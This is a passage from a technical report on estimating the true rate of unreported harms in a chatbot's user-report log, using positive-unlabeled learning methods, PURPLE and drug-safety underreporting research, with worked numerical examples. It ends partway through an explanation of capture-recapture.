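Without such a region, many values of p fit the log, as *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) explains. Relabeling any share of the unreported harms as harmless would leave the overall mixture unchanged, but the harmless group would then contain records that look just like harms. To rule this out, researchers assume irreducibility, which means that the harmless records are not themselves a mixture that includes the distribution of harms. *A Variational Approach for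 Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that a common, stronger form of this assumption holds exactly when some region contains only positives (here, harms).

Garg and colleagues search for the region automatically. They train a classifier to separate reported from unlabelled records and use it to score records held out from training. For each possible threshold, they divide the share of unlabelled records above it by the share of reported harms above it. If only harms score above the threshold, this ratio equals p. A higher threshold is more likely to exclude harmless records but leaves fewer records to count, so they pick the threshold with the lowest upper confidence limit on the ratio.

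The chatbot log is too small for the guarantee. If the best region held a tenth of all harms, 95 percent confidence would require at least 88 reported harms in the set-aside data, but the operator has 50 in total.

If no region is pure, the estimate of p is too high even with unlimited data. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) explains that such methods estimate the maximum proportion of positives that the data allow. Suppose the conversations with q(x) = 0.02 are the most harmful kind that the features can distinguish. Their true probability of harm is 0.2, but the method would treat it as 1. It would therefore estimate ρ as 0.02 and p as 0.25, which is five times the true prevalence.

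Rare harms make the problem worse. The result of Garg and colleagues implies that the estimate approaches

p + (1 − p) × (share of harmless records in the region)/(share of harms in the region).

Even a region that seems well chosen, with 10 percent of the harms and 1 percent of the harmless records, can give an estimate of p that is far too high. The estimate is 0.145 when the true p is 0.05, about three times too high, and 0.104 when the true p is 0.005, about 21 times too high.

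Harms in chat logs may rarely have a pure region, because whether bad advice hurts anyone often depends on what the user does afterwards. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that irreducibility can fail in practice, and an operator without confirmed harmless records can do little to check it. A researcher can also assume a particular form for the ratio between the two distributions. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) does this under SCAR and derives how the estimate of p varies across samples, which allows confidence intervals. Those intervals do not account for the possibility that the assumed form is wrong.

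An estimate that is too high can still serve as an upper limit on harm. A system trained to keep that estimate within its harm budget would be too cautious but would not exceed the budget. But this depends on every harm being equally likely to be reported (SCAR), and users may report unmistakable harms more often than less obvious ones.

### What the finite-sample bounds imply for rare harms

*Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) gives bounds on how much data PU learning needs when the reported harms and unlabelled records come from separate random samples. The bounds depend on d_VC, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of classifiers is, and ε, the extra error the user will tolerate.

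If some classifier in the class makes no errors, the learner doesn't need to know p. It picks a classifier that flags every reported harm and as few unlabelled records as possible, and the numbers of reported harms and unlabelled records it needs grow roughly as d_VC/ε. If every classifier makes some errors, those numbers grow roughly as d_VC/ε², and the learner must know p.

For rare harms, ε must be much smaller than p, because a classifier that flags nothing has an error rate of only p. If harms become ten times rarer and ε shrinks in proportion, the guarantee for the case with errors requires about a hundred times as many unlabelled records.

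Not knowing p is a bigger obstacle. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that without it, no method can guarantee an error rate below

max(p, 1 − p)/min(p, 1 − p)

times that of the best classifier. The factor is 19 when p is 0.05 and 199 when p is 0.005. If the best classifier erred on 1 percent of the chatbot's conversations, the guarantee would be 19 percent, which is much worse than flagging nothing.

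More data cannot improve this. In their proof, all the records have identical features, so the log looks the same whether 5 percent of them are harmful or 95 percent. Most operators can rule out 95 percent, and even a rough estimate of p helps a great deal. With an estimate k times the true value, their method reduces the factor to 2k − 1 or 1/(2k − 1), whichever is larger. An estimate twice the true value gives a factor of 3, and one five times the true value, as in the example without a pure region, gives 9. An estimate of half the true value or less gives no guarantee. A low guess is therefore more dangerous than a high one, as Kiryo and colleagues also found in their experiments.

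### How PU methods compare in tests

Wang and colleagues compared 17 PU methods on two image datasets and two smaller tabular ones. No method was best on every dataset, and some of the earliest did well. On one image task, after the correction for a single log, two older methods, the unbiased and non-negative ones, had accuracies of 85.9 and 85.5 percent, compared with 87.1 percent for the best method. On a harder task with the same images, that method's accuracy was 72.6 percent, while the two older methods had 77.2 and 77.7 percent.

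Positives made up about half of the test images, so these rankings may not carry over to rare harms. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) compares methods at prevalences of 0.1 and 0.2. It uses partial AUC, which measures how well a method ranks records within a limited range of false alarm rates and is closer to what an operator with few reviewers needs. On images of handwritten digits at a prevalence of 0.1, the non-negative method scored 0.698, while the other five methods, including the new one, scored between 0.823 and 0.839. The non-negative method was never among the best in this set of comparisons. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) changes the non-negative method's loss function to try to adapt it to rare positives.

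A recent alternative avoids training on each new dataset. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, trained a small transformer, PUICL, on many synthetic PU datasets. It takes the labelled positives and unlabelled records together as one input and returns a probability for each unlabelled record. On 20 tasks made from real tabular data, its average AUC was 0.882, compared with 0.841 for the best of four other methods.

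PUICL suits quick analysis of small tables better than harm logs. Its training data had at most 20 features, between 10 and 90 percent positives among the unlabelled records, and at most two unlabelled records for each labelled one. In the chatbot log, only 4.5 percent of the unlabelled records are positive, and there are 199 unlabelled records for each labelled one. PUICL also assumes SCAR and does not estimate p.

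### Measuring precision and accuracy

Under SCAR, the reported harms are enough to estimate a detector's recall, the share of all harms it flags, but with only 50 reports the estimate is rough. For the detector that flags 40 of the 50, a 95 percent confidence interval for recall is about 67 to 89 percent.

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, needs a correction. Each correct flag has a probability ρ of carrying a report, so the detector's apparent precision, 40/400 = 0.1, is ρ times the true precision. Dividing by ρ = 0.1 gives a precision of 1. An operator who knows p instead can calculate

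precision = p × recall/(share of records flagged) = 0.05 × 0.8/0.04 = 1.

Accuracy can also rank a worse classifier above a better one, which is a more serious problem. The table compares the detector with a classifier that flags nothing.

| | Detector with 400 flags | No flags |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if unreported records count as harmless | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| True accuracy if p = 0.05 | 99.0% | 95.0% |
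| True accuracy if p = 0.01 | 96.6% | 99.0% |

Wang and colleagues recommend a proxy accuracy that uses only PU data and an estimate of p. For a single log it is

2p × recall + (share of records not flagged).

The corrected estimate has an expected value equal to the true accuracy plus p, the prevalence of harm, so it ranks classifiers correctly. At p = 0.05, the detector scores 1.04 and a classifier that never flags anything scores 1.00. The choice between them still depends on p, and they tie at p = 0.025. An operator who underestimates the prevalence could therefore discard a detector that works.

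AUC is easier to use because its ranking of models does not depend on p. Hidden harms among the unlabelled records shrink the distance between the measured AUC and 0.5 by the same proportion for every model. If 4.5 percent of the unreported conversations contain harms, a true AUC of 0.90 would appear as about 0.88. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) shows how to recover true performance curves from the class proportions, and extends the correction to logs with some false reports.

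Bekker and Davis describe another criterion that needs no estimate of p: recall² divided by the share of records flagged. It equals precision times recall divided by p, so classifiers that do well on both score higher. The detector scores 0.8²/0.04 = 16, while flagging every conversation scores 1.

These measures also matter for deciding when to stop training and which settings to keep. Wang and colleagues found that many published PU methods made those decisions with true labels for both classes, which an operator with only a harm log would not have. For one method in their benchmark, accuracy on an image task was 81.8 percent when they chose the settings with true labels and 50.2 percent, about the same as guessing, with the proxy accuracy.

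## Correcting the harm estimate when some harms are reported less than others

Dividing by a single reporting rate works only if users are equally likely to report every harm, and usually they are not. In Bekker and Davis's example, whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on their social and economic status and on how severe their symptoms are. Reporting is case-dependent when its probability varies with the kind of harm, the user or the situation.

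*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) proposes a weaker assumption than SCAR, called selected at random. The reporting probability e(x) may vary, but only with features in the log. Among harms with the same features x, the reported ones are then a fair sample, even though the reported harms as a whole are not a fair sample of all harms.

The assumption fails if something outside the log affects reporting. Suppose users report serious injuries from bad medical advice but not minor ones, and nothing in the conversation separates the two. An operator who counts all harms equally can still correct the estimate using the average reporting probability, but one who weights harms by severity will overestimate the average harm, because the reports come mostly from the worst cases.

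The reporting probability e(x) applies only to harms, but people may have reviewed harmless records too. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) describes doctors who test both ill and healthy patients but store only the positive results. Here e(x) is the probability of a test times the probability that the doctor records a positive result. If a chatbot operator's reviewers save only the harmful conversations they find, the operator likewise loses the record of which conversations were reviewed and found harmless.

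### Weighting each report by 1/e(x)

An operator who knows e(x), the probability that a harm enters the log, can count each report 1/e(x) times, so that each harm counts once on average. Take the short answers (action A) and the long, reassuring answers (action B) from the earlier example, with 10,000 uses of each. Users report harm from A half the time and harm from B a tenth of the time. The 100 reports about A therefore stand for 100 × 2 = 200 harms, and the 50 about B for 50 × 10 = 500. Both totals are correct, and B is again the more harmful action.

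The same idea corrects the training loss. An unreported record contributes loss(g, −1), as if it were harmless, and a reported one contributes

(1/e) loss(g, +1) + (1 − 1/e) loss(g, −1).

With e = 0.1, a report counts as ten harms and as minus nine harmless records. The negative weight makes up for the nine harms that, on average, sit among the unreported records with the wrong label. For any harm, the expected contribution is

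e[(1/e) loss(g, +1) + (1 − 1/e) loss(g, −1)] + (1 − e) loss(g, −1) = loss(g, +1),

which is what complete labels would give. Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues, in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* (2022), credit the proof to Bekker, Robberechts and Davis.

Small reporting probabilities make the estimate unstable. Each harm adds a variance of (1 − e)/e to the estimated total, so the standard deviation is 14 for the 200 harms from A and 67 for the 500 from B. If users reported only 1 percent of the harms from B, the standard deviation would be 222. The operator would expect five reports, each counting as 100 harms, so one report more or less would change the estimate by a fifth.

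Errors in e(x) also distort the estimate most when e(x) is near zero. Using 0.495 instead of 0.5 raises the estimated harm by about 1 percent, but using 0.005 instead of 0.01 doubles it. Weighting cannot correct for kinds of harm that users never report.

### Why the log cannot separate harm from reporting

Operators rarely know e(x), and they cannot work it out from the log alone. Each record contains only the features x and whether there was a report. The probability of a report is q(x) = e(x)h(x) and the probability of none is 1 − q(x), so the likelihood of the log depends on e and h only through their product. For any other function h′(x) between q(x) and 1, setting e′(x) = q(x)/h′(x) gives a pair that assigns the same probability to every possible log, so collecting more data of this kind cannot show which pair is correct.

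Action B, with recorded harm of 0.5 percent, could have either of these explanations:

| | Harm probability, h | Reporting probability, e | Recorded harm, e × h |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is dangerous and poorly reported | 5% | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| B is fairly safe and well reported | 1% | 0.5 | 0.5% |

If the real harm from A is 2 percent, B is worse than A in the first case and better in the second, so we can't tell from the log even which action to prefer.

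Filling in zeros amounts to setting e(x) to 1 for every harm. Gerych and colleagues point out that this also fits the data perfectly. A search for the e and h that best fit the log may therefore return this answer or any other that fits equally well.

Weng and Engelhard note that the two functions can be swapped. They simulated 4,000 patients with four features. Two features determined who had a condition, and the other two determined how soon a doctor would diagnose it. One method fitted both functions with all four features. Its average AUC for the condition was 0.57, little better than guessing, and much of what it learned about the condition ended up in its model of reporting. Assuming a constant reporting rate instead gave an AUC of 0.83.

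Identifying e(x) therefore requires further information or a further assumption. Under SCAR, a pure region, where every record is harmful, was enough, but here it gives e(x) only within that region. An operator who knows how often users report leaked card numbers still does not know how often they report bad medical advice. Gerych and colleagues prove that if e(x) can be any function of the features, neither a pure region nor irreducibility identifies it.

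### Assumptions about the features

One way to break the tie is to decide in advance which features affect reporting. In Weng and Engelhard's simulation, the same method reached an AUC of 0.90 once its reporting model could use only the two features that governed diagnosis, which matched a model trained on the true labels. On real records of 10,000 patients with simulated gaps in diabetes diagnoses, the method was best or tied for best in all seven scenarios.

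A chatbot operator might assume that reporting depends only on whether the user's version of the app has a report button. Then e is constant among users with the same version, and a topic with three times as many reports has three times as much harm. The assumption alone does not determine the level of harm, since doubling h everywhere and halving e everywhere fits the reports equally well. It also doesn't allow comparisons between versions, unless the version has no effect on harm. Fitting a logistic formula to each function can determine the level and allow these comparisons, but the results then depend on the formula being right. AUC measures only ranking, so the good scores above are no evidence that the estimated level was correct.

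The assumption is also hard to apply when nobody can name the relevant features. Weng and Engelhard ran into this problem in a study of autism diagnoses, where 256 abstract numbers summarised each child's medical history. The same problem would arise with chat logs that store conversations as similar lists of numbers.

Gerych and colleagues give two other conditions that identify e(x). Under the first, local certainty, the features determine whether a record is harmful, so h(x) is always 0 or 1. For a harmful record, q(x) then equals e(x), so an ordinary classifier trained to predict reports gives the reporting probability. Reporting can follow any pattern. Local certainty is a reasonable assumption for leaked card numbers, which are visible in the text. It fails for advice that hurts only some of the people who follow it, so the method would treat every conversation of that kind as harmful.

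The second condition allows uncertain harms but restricts reporting. It is a stricter form of the probabilistic gap mentioned earlier: e(x) = k h(x) for some constant k, and some records are certain to be harmful. Then q(x) = k h(x)², the highest value of q(x) is k, and

h(x) = √(q(x)/k), e(x) = √(k q(x)).

Assuming only that reporting rises with harm is not enough to determine h. For q = 0.01, one solution in which e and h rise together gives h = 0.1 and e = 0.1, while another gives h = 0.215 and e = 0.046.

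This condition would not help the operator choose between A and B. With k = 0.5, it turns recorded harm rates of 1.0 percent for A and 0.5 percent for B into estimates of 14 and 10 percent, when the true rates are 2 and 5 percent. The square root preserves the order of the recorded rates, so if that order is wrong, the corrected order is also wrong.

Gerych and colleagues tested both methods on data with simulated reporting. On photographs with arbitrary reporting probabilities, the first method's estimates of e(x) were off by 0.13 on average and the second's by 0.31. When reporting was proportional to h(x), the errors were 0.10 and 0.09. The choice of method mattered more for the classifiers they trained afterwards. On Adult, a standard benchmark to which they had added overlap between the classes, the classifier based on local certainty was wrong 75 percent of the time, compared with 25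 percent for the other.

In *PUe*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) take their weights from causal inference, where similar weights correct for who received a treatment. They divide each weight 1/e(x) by the sum of the weights over all labelled records, then multiply by a known prevalence p. An error that halves every e(x) then has no effect. But the estimated level of harm now comes from p, which an operator would have to learn in some other way.

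To estimate e(x), they train a neural network to tell labelled records from unlabelled ones, with a penalty if its outputs do not add up to the number of labelled records. The network's output is close to e(x)h(x), so it estimates e(x) well only where h(x) is near 1. This roughly holds for the image tasks in their tests, because a picture that looks like a truck is almost certainly of a truck. In a log where harms are uncertain, the weights would be too large wherever h(x) is small.

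Their weights raised the non-negative method's accuracy from 87.8 to 92.5 percent on handwritten digits, but by less than one point on photographs and by 0.2 points on brain scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. The improvement also shrank when labelling was extremely uneven, which they attribute to reporting probabilities close to zero.

### Information from another log, from raters or from timing

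*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) uses a second log. It assumes that harmless records look the same in both logs, while the harms may be completely different. The method first applies ordinary PU learning to the old log and weights its unlabelled records by their probability of being harmless. The weighted records show what harmless use looks like, so whatever else the new log contains must be harm.

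Suppose 3 percent of harmless conversations in the old log were about drug interactions. The new log has 10,000 conversations and a known harm rate of 5 percent, so 9,500 are harmless and about 285 of those should be about drug interactions. If 400 conversations are on that topic, about 115 of them are harmful, even if nobody complained about any of them. But a news story about drug interactions could cause the same increase by prompting more harmless questions.

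In one test the labelled positives were images of the digits 1 and 3, and the classifier had to find 5s and 7s among 0s and 2s. The three versions of the method made errors on 3.1 to 4.0 percent of images, compared with 30.9 percent for the non-negative method. In a harder test, the classifier trained on email from 2005 and had to find spam in email from 2007, when the legitimate messages also came from a different source. The best version's error rate was 25.1 percent, below the non-negative method's 40.5 percent but far above the 0.6 percent possible with full labels.

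This helps when harms change over time, for instance after an update to the chatbot. It does not correct biased reporting in a single log, because the harms reported in the old log must be representative of all the harms in that log. It also requires knowing the prevalence of harms in both logs.

Raters can also supply confidence scores. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-Unlabeled Data with Confidence* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every labelled record comes with a score r(x), the probability that a record with its features is positive. Since r(x) = h(x), the reporting probability is q(x)/r(x), and each report gets the weight r(x)/q(x). For example, if q(x) = 0.01 and r(x) = 0.1, a report gets a weight of 10.

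They prove that the scores need not be accurate to give the best possible ranking, as long as they put records in the right order. Raters who are consistently overconfident therefore don't make the ranking worse. The estimated number of harms does depend on accurate scores, because doubling every score would double the estimate.

In the main tests, with 25 to 100 labelled positives among 5,000 records, the confidence scores raised the average AUC on handwritten digits from 0.877 to 0.898. Those scores came from a classifier trained on 10,000 fully labelled records, which an operator with only a harm log would not have. With scores from human annotators, the average AUC on one set of photographs was 0.599, compared with 0.600 without scores. The annotators' confidence was close to 1 for most labelled images, so it carried almost no information. Harm reviewers could easily give equally uninformative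 scores, because someone who knows that a user complained about an injury will give a score near 1, while the method requires the probability of harm across all conversations with the same features.

The timing of reports can also help. Weng and Engelhard study medical models that estimate whether a patient will ever be diagnosed and how long that will take. For a harm with features x, e(x) is then the probability that the diagnosis arrives before the records end. In the simulation above, such a model reached an AUC of 0.89 without information about which features affected diagnosis. When the length of follow-up also depended on the features, its AUC fell to 0.59, but a more flexible version reached 0.85.

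These models need follow-up long enough for new diagnoses to stop, so that the people still undiagnosed are free of the condition. In a harm log, reports will stop even though many harms remain unreported. Timing can therefore correct for late reports but cannot reveal harms that users will never report. Weng and Engelhard recommend these models only when reporting is selective and nobody can identify the features it depends on.

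### PURPLE: comparing groups without knowing the level

Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, ask for less. Their method, PURPLE, estimates how much more common a condition is in one group than in another, without estimating how common it is in either. It makes three assumptions:

- There are no false reports.
- Within each group g, every harm has the same reporting probability c_g, which may differ between groups.
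- Records with the same features have the same harm probability h(x) in every group.

The probability of a report is then h(x)c_g. PURPLE fits this product to the data, with a logistic regression for h(x) and one number for each group. It can learn h(x) only up to an unknown constant, because multiplying h(x) by some factor and dividing every c_g by it changes nothing. The constant cancels in the ratio

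prevalence in group a / prevalence in group b = (average of h(x) in group a) / (average of h(x) in group b).

Suppose the chatbot has 10,000 conversations through a mobile app and 10,000 through a website. Of the medical conversations, 10 percent are harmful, and of all others, 1 percent are. App users report half of the harms in their conversations, and website users report a tenth of the harms in theirs.

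| | App | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Other conversations | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Real harms | 280 | 640 |
| Reports about medical conversations | 100 | 60 |
| Reports about other conversations | 40 | 4 |

The website has fewer than half as many reports as the app but about 2.3 times as many harms. In both groups, a medical conversation is ten times as likely as any other to be reported, so PURPLE can give medical conversations a score of 10 and the rest a score of 1. The average score is 6.4 for the website and 2.8 for the app, and dividing the first by the second gives the correct ratio of about 2.3. Comparing the same kind of conversation across groups also shows that app users are five times as likely to report a harm.

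*Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson, 2024), the later, published version of the work, compares PURPLE with four earlier methods. In fully simulated data, only PURPLE recovered the true ratio both when the features separated sick from healthy patients perfectly and when they did not. The next tests used real symptoms from about 450,000 hospital visits and simulated who was ill, in four settings that included endometriosis and partner violence. Some earlier methods gave ratios more than four times the true value, and each was too high or too low depending on how many cases went undiagnosed. PURPLE stayed accurate, but the simulations satisfied its central assumption that patients with the same symptoms have the same probability of illness in both groups.

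If that assumption fails, the direction of the error is sometimes predictable. PURPLE underestimates the difference between groups when the group with more harm also has a higher probability of harm for the same features. Shanmugam and Pierson argue that this is the plausible case. For example, if a woman and a man arrive at hospital with the same injuries, partner violence is more likely to have caused the woman's. In the chatbot example, if the same kind of conversation were twice as dangerous on the website, the true ratio would be 4.6, but PURPLE would still estimate 2.3. If it were half as dangerous there, the true ratio would be 1.1, and PURPLE's estimate would be too high.

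Shanmugam and Pierson suggest two checks. One compares the model's fit with that of a model that lets each feature's effect vary by group. The other tests whether predicted report rates match actual report rates within every group. Neither would catch the failures just described, because a constant factor between groups looks the same as a difference in reporting.

Uneven reporting within a group is a more serious concern for harm logs, and the checks can also miss it. Suppose medical conversations were ten times as likely as others to be harmful, but medical harms were a tenth as likely to be reported, both in the app and on the website. Medical and other conversations would draw reports at the same rate within each group, so PURPLE would estimate that they were equally harmful and that harm was equally prevalent in the app and on the website.

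### What PURPLE found in real records

Doctors correctly record an estimated quarter of intimate partner violence cases, and the share varies with the patient's race. Shanmugam and colleagues applied PURPLE to 293,297 emergency visits at a Boston-area hospital and to a national sample of 33.1 million visits from 2019. They estimated higher prevalence among patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and among patients who were not legally married, were not white, or lived in poorer or metropolitan areas. The differences by race were uncertain in the hospital data. In the 2021 version, violence was about twice as common among legally unmarried patients.

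The correction made the clearest difference to the trend across income levels. PURPLE's estimates fell as income rose, as earlier research would suggest, while the recorded diagnoses showed no consistent trend. The agreement with earlier research is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the simulations because nobody knows the true ratios. The results also cover only people who went to an emergency department.

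The 2021 version applies PURPLE to data closer to AI logs: some 448,000 comments on news sites, each labelled toxic if most annotators thought so. Among comments without that label, more annotators had called the 10% that PURPLE rated most likely to be toxic "toxic" than had done so for the rest. PURPLE had thus picked out comments that a sizeable minority of annotators objected to.

### When a relative answer is enough

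A relative estimate of harm is enough if the constraint is also relative. An operator might require that a new version of the chatbot cause no more harm than the current one, or that no group of users suffer more than 1.5 times as much harm as another. An unknown constant in the estimate multiplies both sides of such a rule, so it cancels.

But PURPLE cannot simply treat actions A and B as its two groups. If the features include only the user's question, PURPLE's third assumption would imply that the two actions are equally harmful. The features would have to describe what makes B dangerous, such as discouraging a visit to the doctor. Harms from that advice would also have to be as likely to be reported as other harms in the same group, and in the example they are not.

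A fixed budget also requires knowing the absolute level of harm, which can be calculated from the ratio and one reliable prevalence estimate. For example, if experts labelled a random sample of app conversations and found a prevalence of 2.8 percent, the ratio of 2.3 would imply a prevalence of 6.4 percent on the website, without any sampling there.

Even without that figure, the ratio can show that harm has exceeded a limit. App users report at most 100 percent of their harms, and website users are a fifth as likely to report, so website users report at most 20 percent of theirs. Their 64 reports must then represent at least 320 harms, a prevalence of 3.2 percent. An operator with a 1 percent limit would know that the website was over it, even though recorded harm is only 0.64 percent. But the same reports would also fit a prevalence of 64 percent, so PURPLE alone could not show that the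 website was within any reasonable limit.

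## How drug safety monitoring estimates unreported adverse events

PURPLE can compare groups, but a fixed harm budget requires an absolute number of harms, which cannot be determined from the log alone. Drug regulators face the same problem. Clinical trials are usually too small to reveal rare side effects, so once a drug is on sale, regulators depend on doctors, pharmacists and patients to report reactions they suspect it caused. Most reactions go unreported. Researchers have spent decades estimating how many are missing, mostly by using additional data, such as a second list of cases or records from a group of closely monitored patients.

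### Why suspected reactions go unreported

Americans can report a suspected drug reaction to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or to the manufacturer, which must pass the report on to the FDA. Reporting is voluntary for patients. Some countries require health professionals to report, but many professionals do not know this. *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* (Graeff, Wehler and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 43 percent of German general practitioners knew they had to report.

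*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of why professionals do not report reactions. The review sorted the reasons using a 1976 list known as the "seven deadly sins", which later researchers extended. Ignorance, which includes the belief that only serious or unexpected reactions need a report, came up in 56 studies. Lethargy came up in 55, and covers lack of time, lack of interest and forgetfulness. In 22 studies, professionals thought it nearly impossible to be certain that a particular drug had caused a reaction. These figures are counts of studies. Where researchers asked about ignorance, an average of 38 percent of respondents gave it as a reason.

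Reporting also depends on the type of reaction. Aung, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, cite research on why physicians don't report reactions. In that research, 76 percent said the reaction was already well known, 71 percent that it was too trivial and 66 percent that its cause was uncertain. Physicians were most likely to report a serious, previously unknown reaction to a new drug. Reports of a harm can therefore decline because doctors have become used to it, even if it is as common as before.

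Much less is known about why patients don't report reactions. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, found only 13 studies. In ten of them, some patients did not report because they did not recognise a reaction, or did not know that they could report it or how. Some had already recovered or stopped taking the drug, and others thought reporting was a professional's job. Three studies found that people with more education were more likely to report. The results for age conflicted.

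Surveys like these mostly capture reactions that someone noticed but chose not to report. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives*, 55 of 132 professionals had never filed a report, and 43 of those 55 said they had never come across a suspected reaction. Some of them had probably seen one without recognising it. The surveys may also miss the least interested people, and none of the 65 studies of professionals described those who did not respond.

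Reports can also go missing after they are written. Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues (2023), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, traced suspected reactions in one municipality in Ghana over five years. About 97 percent never reached the national centre. Nearly all of the missing reports had reached the municipal health office, which did not forward them. These 1,188 reports came from public health programmes such as school deworming. They only needed forwarding, so better training for doctors would have done little to help.

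### How many reactions go unreported

The estimate researchers quote most often comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), which collected 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the reactions found by intensive data collection with those in a reporting system. Across the studies, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 94 percent, with an interquartile range of 82 to 98 percent.

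The median reporting rate ρ was 0.06, and the middle half of the studies had rates between 0.02 and 0.18. To estimate the real number of harms, an analyst would multiply the number of reports by 17 at the median rate, by 50 at the lower end of that range and by 5.6 at the upper end. Because the multiplier varies so widely, a typical reporting rate is a poor correction for any particular set of reports. The true rates may also be lower, because intensive data collection misses some reactions too.

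Serious reactions often go unreported too. In five studies of general practice, the median share unreported was 95 percent for all reactions and 80 percent for more serious ones. But in five hospital studies, the median for more serious reactions was 95 percent. Aung and colleagues cite a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Of 674 cases over six years, only 4 percent were reported to the national monitoring programme.

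Newer American estimates vary even more. Alatawi and Hansen (2017), in *Empirical estimation of under-reporting*, divided the number of reports to the FDA by estimates of how many people used each drug, then compared the result with the expected rate of known side effects. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the estimated share of cases reported ranged from about 0.01 to 44 percent, depending on the side effect. For biological drugs, it ranged from 0.002 to over 100 percent. A share above 100 percent means that some usage figures or expected rates were too low, or that some reports were false.

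*The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (Miller, McNeil and colleagues, 2020) estimates how many severe vaccine reactions are reported to VAERS, the US system, and cites older estimates for other reactions.

| Event after vaccination | Estimated share reported |
|---|---|
| Rash, measles, mumps and rubella vaccine | Under 1% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome (a nerve disorder), 2012–13 seasonal flu vaccine | 12% |
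| Anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), seasonal flu vaccine | 13% |
| A form of bowel obstruction, rotavirus vaccine | 47% |
| Polio caused by the oral polio vaccine | 68% |
| Anaphylaxis, 2009 pandemic flu vaccine | 76% |

The two anaphylaxis figures differ by a factor of almost six, even though the vaccines are similar. Health authorities promoted reporting heavily during the 2009 pandemic, and Miller and colleagues suggest that this may explain the higher figure. If so, an operator should not expect a reporting rate measured during a publicity campaign to hold a year later.

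### Comparing reports with active surveillance

The most direct way to estimate a reporting rate is to follow some users closely, ask them about harms, and compare the result with voluntary reports. The two groups differ in size, so each count needs dividing by exposure, such as the number of doses:

ρ ≈ (voluntary reports per dose)/(harms found by active surveillance per dose).

Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, estimated underreporting for two of their employer's products. In Peru, staff telephoned 246 patients using one of them, a glaucoma eye drop, three times over 60 days and learned of 94 reactions. At one daily dose per patient per day, that is 64 reactions per 10,000 doses. Over five and a half years, the company sold about 195 million daily doses elsewhere in Latin America and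 received 75 voluntary reports, or 0.0038 per 10,000 doses. The voluntary reporting rate was therefore 0.006 percent of the reaction rate found in Peru, or about one report for every 16,600 reactions. For the other product, artificial tears, it was one in 28,000.

These rates are roughly a thousand times lower than Hazell and Shakir's median, largely because the calls uncovered reactions that few people would report unless asked. All 94 reactions to the glaucoma drop were mild, and 76 were eye irritation, which the product's label already mentioned. By contrast, 18 of the 75 voluntary reports described moderate or severe reactions.

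A single ratio hides such differences, but the published counts allow a separate calculation for each reaction. The reporting rate was about 0.002 percent for irritation and 0.009 percent for blurred vision. Blurred vision was nearly five times as likely to be reported, although this estimate rests on only five cases from the calls and six reports. The rate can't be calculated for moderate and severe reactions because none turned up in the calls. A surveillance group large enough to measure common, mild harms can be far too small to measure serious ones.

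The comparison also assumes that harm per dose is the same in both groups. The glaucoma patients in the surveillance group were all in Peru, and none of the voluntary reports came from there. Patients may not have used every dose sold. And if irritation usually begins soon after a patient starts treatment, there would be more reactions per dose in 60 days of follow-up than in years of continuous use, which would make the reporting rate look lower than it is.

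Miller and colleagues used the same method with a much larger reference group, the linked health records of about nine million Americans. Even a group that large can be too small for a rare harm. They estimated that 64 percent of Guillain-Barré cases after a human papillomavirus vaccine were reported, but the reference group had only one case among 2.8 million doses. Allowing for chance in that one case alone, the data would fit any reporting rate from about 11 percent to 100 percent.

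Active surveillance can have its own selection bias. Graeff and colleagues compared 2,022 voluntary reports in Germany with 2,215 drug reactions that trained staff recorded in four emergency departments. People aged 80 or over accounted for 11 percent of the voluntary reports and 27 percent of the emergency cases. But the emergency study included only people ill enough to come to hospital and, in most cases, able to give written consent. Only 12 percent of its cases were non-serious, compared with almost half of the voluntary reports, so it would be a poor reference for milder harms.

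### Capture-recapture

When no source is close to complete, two incomplete ones can still give an estimate of the total. Ecologists developed this method to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later count how many in a second catch are marked.

Suppose there are N harms. One source records each harm with probability p₁ and another with probability p₂. If the sources are independent, the expected numbers of harms in the first source, in the second and in both are

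n₁ = Np₁, n₂ = Np₂, m = Np₁p₂.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves N:

N = n₁n₂/m.

Suppose the first source contains 200 harms and the second contains 150, with 30 in common. The first source then contains 30 of the second's 150 harms, or 20 percent. If it also contains 20 percent of all harms, the total is 200/0.2 = 1,000. Together the sources contain 200 + 150 − 30 = 320 different harms, so 680 are in neither.

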